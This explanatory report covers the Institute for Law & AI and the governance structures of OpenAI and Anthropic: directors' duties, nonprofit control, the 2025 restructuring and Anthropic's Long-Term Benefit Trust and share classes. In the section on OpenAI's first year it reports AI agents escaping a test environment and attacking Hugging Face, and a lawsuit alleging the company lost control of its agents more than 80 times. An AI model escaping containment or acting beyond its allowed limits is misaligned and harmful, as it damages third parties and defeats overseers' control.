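# The Institute for Law &amp; AI and the corporate structures of AI developers

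## What is the Institute for Law &amp; AI, and what has it written about how AI companies are organised?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a legal research organisation based in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. Its lawyers study how legislatures and regulators could deal with increasingly capable AI, and they advise some of those bodies directly. A related subject is how AI companies are organised, which includes who picks a company's directors, what goals the directors must pursue, and who can sue them if they pursue others.

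In most companies, shareholders hold control and the goal is profit. Two leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have used different structures. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and from 2019 to 2025 it ran its business under a capped-profit structure, in which the nonprofit held control and investors could earn only a limited return. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of its board. LawAI has published little about either arrangement. Most of the legal analysis comes from other scholars, a few of whom also have ties to LawAI.

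### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

Accounts of the founding differ slightly. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the organisation to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School two years earlier. The founders probably discussed the idea before they set up the organisation, since its public introduction on the forum dates from August 2020.

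The founders first asked which areas of law most deserved research. They looked at areas including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions, then settled on AI as the most pressing and dropped the rest. Judging by posts on the forum, the name changed in the winter of 2023–24. A November 2023 post still linked to the old project's website, and a February 2024 post advertised a LawAI fellowship.

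LawAI had 28 staff at the end of 2025, up from 20 a year before, and spent $5.1 million that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Foundations and individual donors fund the organisation. Its staff work in three teams. US Law and Policy studies the powers of regulators, the control of computing hardware, and liability and insurance. EU Law focuses on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that govern general-purpose models. Legal Frontiers develops newer ideas, chiefly "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions. LawAI also consults for governments, academics and industry. In 2025 it drafted model legislation and briefed legislative staff in the United States, and Winter, its director, advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of a code of practice for AI developers.

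This programme does not cover corporate structure. In November 2026, LawAI's *Research* page listed seven workstreams, ranging from computing hardware to a German AI safety institute, and none dealt with boards, charters or shareholders. The annual report adds eight topics that Legal Frontiers might take up later. The closest to corporate structure is the regulation of "internal deployment", a company's use of its own models inside the business, but this still concerns what the state should require of a company. The emphasis makes sense because LawAI's main audience is people who write and enforce public rules, whereas directors' duties are mostly worked out between companies, their investors and state courts.

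### What LawAI has published on the subject

The LawAI publication most clearly related to how AI companies are organised is a November 2026 commentary, "Anthropic IPO's Disclosure Risks Are Due Diligence in Safety". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the title suggests that the commentary covers what Anthropic tells investors about risk. The titles LawAI lists for August 2025 to May 2026 include no paper on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or on OpenAI's restructuring, although OpenAI completed that restructuring in October 2025.

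Several other titles address related subjects. "AI Nationalization", which LawAI lists for August 2026, is about state ownership. A research article from February 2026 covers outside audits of frontier developers, and blog posts from 2025 cover protection for whistleblowers inside them. The work that LawAI lists from its Legal Priorities years includes a 2021 article by O'Keefe on how AI companies could regulate themselves as an industry without breaking antitrust law. O'Keefe has also written about how AI companies might share very large profits, which is closer to the subject of caps on investors' returns, but the 2021 and 2022 titles include nothing by him on that.

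LawAI sometimes adds its associates' writing to its catalogue well after publication, which limits what readers can infer from a missing title. "OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?", a December 2024 commentary by Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Peter Salib, is missing from the list for late 2024 that LawAI had online in 2025, but appears in the version it had online in 2026.

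### Who speaks for LawAI

Articles in the catalogue do not necessarily represent LawAI's position either. LawAI's *Blog* carries posts by staff and guest authors, and their views differ: "The Case for AI Liability" appeared there in June 2025 and "The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance" four months later. LawAI occasionally publishes a view under its own name, as it did in June 2023 with "LawAI's Thoughts on Proposed Updates to U.S. Federal Benefit-Cost Analysis", by Winter, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Frazier. No comparable statement on corporate structure has turned up.

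The distinction matters most for Frazier and Rozenshtein because both are law professors or lecturers with LawAI ties who have written about the structure of AI companies for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

Frazier held a summer fellowship at LawAI in 2023 and then became a research affiliate, according to LawAI's *Prof Kevin Frazier* page, and the 2025 annual report still lists him as one. His main post is at the University of Texas School of Law, where he directs a programme on AI innovation and law. The school's profile, *Kevin Frazier*, also credits him with founding a group of scholars that helps AI developers, including Anthropic, fit their internal governance to their missions. He and O'Keefe wrote a paper on automated compliance, which LawAI published in its working paper series. His article on OpenAI's structure appeared in Lawfare on 15 May 2025. LawAI's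 blog has no entries for that month, and it is unclear whether LawAI carries the article elsewhere.

Rozenshtein was a visiting senior fellow at LawAI in 2025. The University of Minnesota, where he is an associate professor, lists a grant for his time as a fellow and adviser at LawAI from August 2025 to January 2026. He has since become a senior research affiliate and taken leave from the university to join Anthropic. LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* page lists both roles and five recent publications, which cover subjects such as presidential power and open AI models but not corporate structure.

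Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed OpenAI's plans in a May 2025 podcast episode, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). They appeared under the names of their law schools and Lawfare, and the introduction of the speakers doesn't mention LawAI. Their work on corporate structure is best read as their own rather than LawAI's. There are also connections to the companies involved: Rozenshtein now works for Anthropic, Frazier's group assists it, and O'Keefe, LawAI's director of research, used to lead a policy team at OpenAI.

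### Directors' duties in three kinds of organisation

Directors control property that is not theirs, so the law places them under fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and bad faith, and the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Whose interests count, and who can sue over them, depends on the organisation's legal form and the state where it incorporated. Large American companies often incorporate in Delaware. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* attributes the state's importance largely to its Chancery Court, which specialises in business disputes.

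In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. They may spend money on staff, customers or safety if they can connect the spending to the company's long-term value. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. Shareholders who think the directors have breached their duties usually sue on the company's behalf, and any damages then go to the company. Members of the public can't sue over a breach of those duties, though someone injured by the company's product can sue over the injury.

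A nonprofit can make money, but it has no shareholders and may not pay its surplus out to owners. If it is a charity, its directors must serve the charitable purpose in its founding documents. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits humanity. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, relies heavily on that wording. The signatories argue that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but that building it is not its purpose. At least three Nobel laureates backed the letter, as Weiss (2026) notes in a law review article, but none of them could have sued simply as a concerned citizen. A charity like OpenAI exists to benefit the public, and the state attorney general is mainly responsible for acting on the public's behalf, though a charity's own directors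 can sometimes sue as well. The signatories therefore addressed their letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is much younger. It grew out of the work of B Lab, an organisation that certified companies for good social conduct and came to think that certification was too weak. B Lab helped to draft a model law, Maryland passed the first version in 2010, and Delaware later passed its own. A Delaware PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of the people whom the company materially affects, and the particular public benefit in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Marcus Wolter, a corporate lawyer interviewed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's New Corporate Structure Sets Up a Tangled Legal Future, Experts Say*, thought the form was a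 better one for OpenAI, partly because directors need only balance these interests and the company could raise money more easily.

Enforcement is the weak point of a Delaware PBC. Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The people the public benefit is supposed to reach cannot sue over it, and the attorney general, who oversees charities, has no general role in policing it. An analysis in ProMarket slightly overstates the problem when it holds that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether it serves the public good.

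### One decision under all three forms

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has finished a profitable model, and its safety staff report a one-in-twenty chance that criminals will use it to cripple hospital computer systems. The staff want six months to remove the danger, which would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales. An attack would do $40 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $4 billion through lawsuits and lost business. The expected damage from immediate release is one-twentieth of $40 billion, or $2 billion, but the company's expected share is only $200 million. Shareholders can therefore expect to be $800 million better off with immediate release, even though delay is $1 billion better when everyone's losses are counted, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting.

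The board of an ordinary corporation may still delay the release. It could reasonably believe that the $200 million understates the harm to the company's reputation, or that an attack would bring harsh regulation, and a court would very likely defer to it. But it cannot safely announce that shareholders will be permanently worse off and that it is delaying purely for the public's sake. A Delaware court rejected roughly that reasoning in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), when the controlling directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist defended measures against a minority shareholder by appealing to the site's culture of community service. If the board releases the model instead, the hospitals have no say beforehand.

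For a charity with a purpose like OpenAI's, the $2 billion counts in full, because harming the public undermines that purpose. The lost $1 billion counts only as money that could have served the purpose. The board could more easily defend delay, and it has no shareholders to complain. To defend release, it would need to tie the decision to the mission, for instance by arguing that the income would pay for safety research or that a more careless rival is about to launch something similar. Such arguments are not absurd, and courts give charity boards latitude too. But an attorney general could investigate and, if the real motive looked like money, sue.

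The directors of a PBC must consider both the shareholders' $800 million and the hospitals' losses, but they can lawfully choose either a delay or a release. If a shareholder sued over a delay, the charter would give the directors a defence. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty against a release, and on these figures they gain from it. The PBC form therefore protects a board that wants to wait but puts very little pressure on one that doesn't, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

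A PBC can also adopt stricter terms than the statute's, as OpenAI did in 2025. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the directors of OpenAI's new PBC must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. Under that rule, directors could not justify releasing the model on the ground that the $1 billion in lost sales would hurt shareholders.

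## Did the law require OpenAI's nonprofit to stay in control?

No court has answered this question. In 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They then agreed not to oppose a restructuring that kept a weaker form of that control. Elon Musk took a related claim to trial in 2026 and lost because he had sued too late. The unresolved legal arguments from 2025 could come up again if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

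### How the capped-profit structure put the mission first

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain. Its research soon needed far more money. GPT-3, for example, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as a model from two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

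In 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money. Each investor's return was capped at a fixed multiple of the original investment, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. If the multiple were ten, an investor who put in $1 billion could take out at most $10 billion.

The caps limited only what investors could gain, but two other features governed how the company was managed. Under its operating agreement, the contract that sets a limited liability company's rules, the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also had full management control through a second company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the subsidiary. If the nonprofit's board thought a model was too dangerous to release, it could stop the release itself.

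Because the charity's board ran the business, the attorneys general could also question business decisions that betrayed the charitable purpose.

OpenAI proposed to end the arrangement in December 2024. The subsidiary would become a PBC and run its own affairs, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reason was to raise money from investors, who wanted ordinary shares. Some had made their funding conditional on a simpler structure.

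### Frazier's argument

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI partly retreated and announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC, but did not explain what control would mean. Frazier's Lawfare article appeared ten days later.

In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) likens OpenAI's nonprofit status to a contract with California and Delaware. OpenAI received tax exemption and the other benefits of that status, and in return it committed itself to a specific purpose. Frazier accepts that this purpose is broad enough to cover many activities and structures.

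He also cites OpenAI's own statements about that purpose. Greg Brockman, its president, said on a podcast in 2019 that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it. A company blog post from May 2023 made a similar point. Frazier argues that these statements have legal weight because courts in both states can look beyond a charity's founding documents when interpreting those documents. The statements are a problem for OpenAI because a charity that does not need to build AGI first cannot justify weaker safeguards just by showing that they would help it compete.

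Finally, Frazier compares the operating agreement, which ranked the mission above profit, with the rules for a PBC, whose directors only have to balance the two. He adds that without the power to appoint and remove those directors, the nonprofit might have little means of enforcing the mission. He does not conclude that the plan was unlawful. That decision belonged to the two attorneys general, but he thinks they were the wrong people to make it because states lack the resources and may enforce the law unevenly. He would prefer a federal charter for frontier developers, with a single authority such as Congress approving their structures.

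The step about outside evidence is weaker than Frazier suggests. According to the notes to the April letter from Not for Private Gain, California courts will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning that the words can reasonably bear, but Delaware courts will do so only if the text is ambiguous. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and a purpose can be broad without being ambiguous. Also, while Brockman's remark suggests that building AGI is not the purpose, it does not suggest that the nonprofit must control whoever builds it.

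Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to that in his 2023 testimony to Congress, when he listed the nonprofit's control among the features that kept the company focused on its mission. Even his testimony shows only that OpenAI's leaders once thought control was a good way to pursue the mission, and boards can usually change how they pursue a mission.

### The case in the open letters

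The April signatories relied mainly on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. It held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that an action that clearly threatens that purpose is beyond the charity's powers. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI developer was such a threat, since no sum of money could buy comparable influence over AGI. They compared it to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

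This is a strong argument against the December plan. After 5 May, though, the critics had to explain what was wrong with a plan under which the nonprofit still chose the directors. In a second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) gave two main reasons.

The first problem is that a PBC's directors owe the balancing duty no matter who elected them. If they approved a risky release because they thought the balance favoured it, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The letter slightly overstates this problem, because the balancing duty leaves directors a lot of discretion and the nonprofit could look for people who would use it cautiously. But the default PBC form wouldn't require directors to be cautious.

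The second reason is that shareholders have limited power. They elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as mergers, but they do not run the company. The signatories quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's observation that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect". As a shareholder, the nonprofit could punish a bad decision afterwards but might not be able to prevent it. The attorneys general could also do less, because they can hold the nonprofit's directors to account only for powers that those directors have. The signatories asked for a clause in the PBC's charter that put the mission first, enforced either by the nonprofit, with contractual powers as strong as its old ones, or by some other independent enforcer.

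### OpenAI's reply, and where the two sides differed

OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote to California's attorney general on 15 May, the day Frazier's article appeared. They were answering a petition from a different coalition, but addressed many of the same issues. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and could veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. They denied that the charity was converting into a business or that anyone had diverted its assets. They said the charity had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, according to an independent valuation, and would now exchange its interests for shares.

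Critics objected that the PBC's directors would legally have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. OpenAI confirmed that they would, but the two sides disagreed about whether a charity with OpenAI's purpose could accept that.

Much depends on how one states the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI's lawyers described the mission in some passages as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and in others as building AGI that does so. Raising money to keep up with Google and Meta directly serves the mission of building it, but if the mission is to ensure a good outcome, the board must also have grounds to believe that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. The articles of incorporation use the word "ensure", so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

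Other disagreements were about facts. The critics had written on 12 May that nobody knew whether the nonprofit could fire directors, and three days later OpenAI promised that the nonprofit could. OpenAI also wrote that its structure had kept many potential investors away. In reply to an earlier version of this claim, the April signatories had written that investors' dislike of the profit caps did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI's retreat in May supports them, since the company went ahead with ordinary shares and kept the nonprofit in charge of appointments.

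Outsiders still cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price in 2025, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that it gave up.

The December plan looks hard to reconcile with *Oberly*, but the case that the law required the nonprofit to keep full management control forever is weaker. A court could well have accepted a different structure if the board had shown that it protected the nonprofit's purpose about as well. The board would probably have found that hard to show for a PBC with only the default duties.

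### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Bonta on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced very similar conditions the next day.

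The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, according to Not for Private Gain. Microsoft holds 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) doesn't list ownership percentages. The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them.

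Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, although investors other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the holders of about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation does not own would have to support a removal that it opposed. That fraction will fall if new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

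The terms on safety and security go well beyond the default for a PBC. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. These terms give the critics much of what they asked for in May, but only for decisions about safety and security.

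The table draws on the comparison by Not for Private Gain.

| | Capped-profit structure (2019–2025) | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
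| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | None by default | None beyond the powers above |

The public gained a great deal compared with the December plan, but compared with the old structure it lost the profit caps, the nonprofit's claim to AGI and the mission's priority in ordinary business decisions. For example, lobbying against a safety law might serve shareholders and harm the mission, and the mission-first rule does not expressly cover lobbying. The Foundation's right to extra shares also rewards it for fast growth, which could make its directors less willing to delay a model.

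The MOU does not make the Foundation's control permanent either. Control lasts as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the California Attorney General agreed that its board may decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but it doesn't need the state's permission. The Attorney General reserved all his rights, so he could still go to court, and the MOU is not a finding that the restructuring was lawful.

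### Musk's lawsuit and the first year

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on 18 May 2026. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose.

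William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, nevertheless told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The trial did produce some evidence about how the new structure works. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. Not for Private Gain (2026), in a September report on OpenAI's compliance, counted this as a good sign, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. Even before this testimony, the nonprofit board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 gave reason to doubt Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when OpenAI restructured that the nonprofit's control was "illusory"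 because it had never imposed its values on the business.

The same report expresses more concern about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt a release does little to prevent damage that a model causes before release. The committee also oversees safety during development, but it is unclear whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes, and the report found no sign that it had staff of its own. The report rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The rating is rightly tentative, because a failure of containment does not by itself show that directors put money first.

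The MOU also required a second Foundation director from outside the PBC's board within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board. The overlap creates no conflict on paper for safety decisions, since both roles require directors to consider only the mission. It is a bigger problem when the Foundation considers removing PBC directors, because nine of the 11 people deciding would be judging themselves or their colleagues.

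The overlap is the main complaint in *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the MOU. It concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also lists business ties that could cloud directors' judgement, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which it says Altman, Brockman and another director hold shares.

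Some of the other charges are weaker. The critics claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but the MOU protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on that point. They also claim that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the MOU requires the PBC to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests, so a Foundation that requests little may still comply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the report card. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training of models.

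California sued the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, and that it has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not the charity law he had used for the MOU. He can therefore win without proving that any director was disloyal to the mission, and a victory would not establish whether the nonprofit had to stay in control.

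## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the company to its mission?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can only partly hold Anthropic to its mission. The trustees choose a majority of the company's directors, and outside investors cannot outvote them on those seats. But the trustees cannot themselves stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule them by acting together. Much of this became clear only on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1), the disclosure document a company must file before it sells shares to the public.

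### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that being a PBC was not enough because a PBC's directors still answer only to its shareholders. Anthropic thought this was a particular problem in AI, which could badly harm people who have no dealings with the company. It wanted to create a shareholder with votes and no financial interest.

As Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the trust, which they describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees normally hold property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also permits purpose trusts like the LTBT, which have a goal instead of beneficiaries. The LTBT shares Anthropic's own goal of balancing profit with the interests of the people the company affects and with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's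 long-term benefit. It pursues this goal through Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors but have almost no financial value.

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the website AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* (2024). Under the charter, the trust would gain the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board later grew to seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, although one of the four is subject to an additional approval requirement.

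The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it has not always had one. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees first outnumbered the other directors on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally has the deciding vote in a tie. The design was not at fault, since the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but five months is a long time to leave its main power unused.

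### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected new members since then. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They decide on appointments themselves, but the 2023 rules required them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), they now give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

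Turnover among the trustees has been high. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was not a trustee in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; one seat was empty.

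The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, so they would need other people's help to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and much of the relevant information belongs to Anthropic. But their main job is to choose directors, and experience running large institutions is useful for that.

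### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

If Anthropic's board approved the release of a model that the trustees considered reckless, the trustees could not veto it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could, however, remove the directors they elected and replace them with people who would reverse the decision.

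The trustees would first have to learn about the release in time. They have a broad right to ask for information, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The charter in force before the share sale also gave the trust advance notice of certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The notice period for a large share transfer was only five days. The trustees would then need to agree, find new directors and wait for the new board to act. The new directors would be bound by the same balancing duty and might also approve the release.

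This is a slow way to stop a single release. It is better suited to correcting a board that repeatedly takes too many risks, and Anthropic designed it for such long-range problems. In 2023 the company gave the example of giving its leaders reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. Directors could also become more cautious because they know the trustees might remove them, even if no one is removed.

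The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release directly, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body, which should make it easier for them to dismiss directors who perform badly.

### Could shareholders override the trust?

The lawyers' 2023 account described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on a change with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", arguing that the design was experimental and might turn out badly. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

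A failsafe of this kind is reasonable in principle, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make serious mistakes that nobody could correct. But Anthropic did not publish the size of the supermajority required. In an earlier post, Stein-Perlman had suggested that the trust might be powerless. If a few big investors such as Amazon and Google held enough of the votes, they could have abolished the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

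The charter reassured him a little, because an amendment affecting the trust needed both a shareholder vote and the approval of at least 75 per cent of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, such an amendment could not pass without the support of at least two of those three.

He still had a serious objection. The trust also depends on a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published and which might give shareholders more power than the charter did. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no means for shareholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. If the failsafe still existed, it had to be in the trust agreement.

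Stein-Perlman also worried about who could sue the trustees. Morley and colleagues mention only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Someone told him that this was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trustees broke the trust's rules, which he found encouraging but had not confirmed. Even if that is correct, investors could sue trustees for neglecting profit, while members of the public have no comparable right to sue them for neglecting safety. With a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, the state attorney general can act for the public.

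### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
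| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can win any such vote on their own. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their single Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders keep their majority even if the company sells more stock or they give away their own, as each has pledged to do with 80 per cent of it.

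There is now much less reason to worry about Amazon and Google. They own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner, but hold it as Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. A hostile investor who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the vote and no control over the trust's four seats.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, however, the founders can still overrule the trust with the employees' support. This protects the trust from outside investors but not from the people running the company, whom it most needs to be able to restrain. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, Anthropic's employees could decide the outcome. Many of them may care a great deal about safety, but they often own stock too. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83,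 and would keep about $4 billion of that after the promised donations. The trustees, by contrast, are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome.

The founders' special vote ends once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, and the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would probably become the most powerful body in the company. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of that share. If it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL.

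Those provisions can also change. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter committed Anthropic to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later replaced this with the present wording about long-term benefit.

### Who can sue the directors

The share sale made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors over the mission. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets a minimum stake for suits over the balancing duty, and for a large company that minimum is far lower once its shares are listed.

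Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that a private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the sale. The 2 per cent that shareholders of an unlisted company need was then worth $19.3 billion, so only a few very large investors could have met the threshold. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or 24,097 shares at $83 each. The financial threshold fell by a factor of nearly 10,000, assuming that Anthropic's charter does not set a stricter one.

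An advocacy group, or a few wealthy people worried about AI, could now buy enough stock to sue over a reckless release. They would probably lose unless the facts were extreme. Delaware law protects balancing decisions much as the business judgment rule protects other decisions, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve them. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious could also sue over the balancing duty, and there are likely to be more of them.

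The trust would struggle to bring such a case alone. Its one Class T share has no claim on profits and falls far short of either threshold, so it would need to join with other shareholders. But it would have little reason to sue, because it can remove most of the directors.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety
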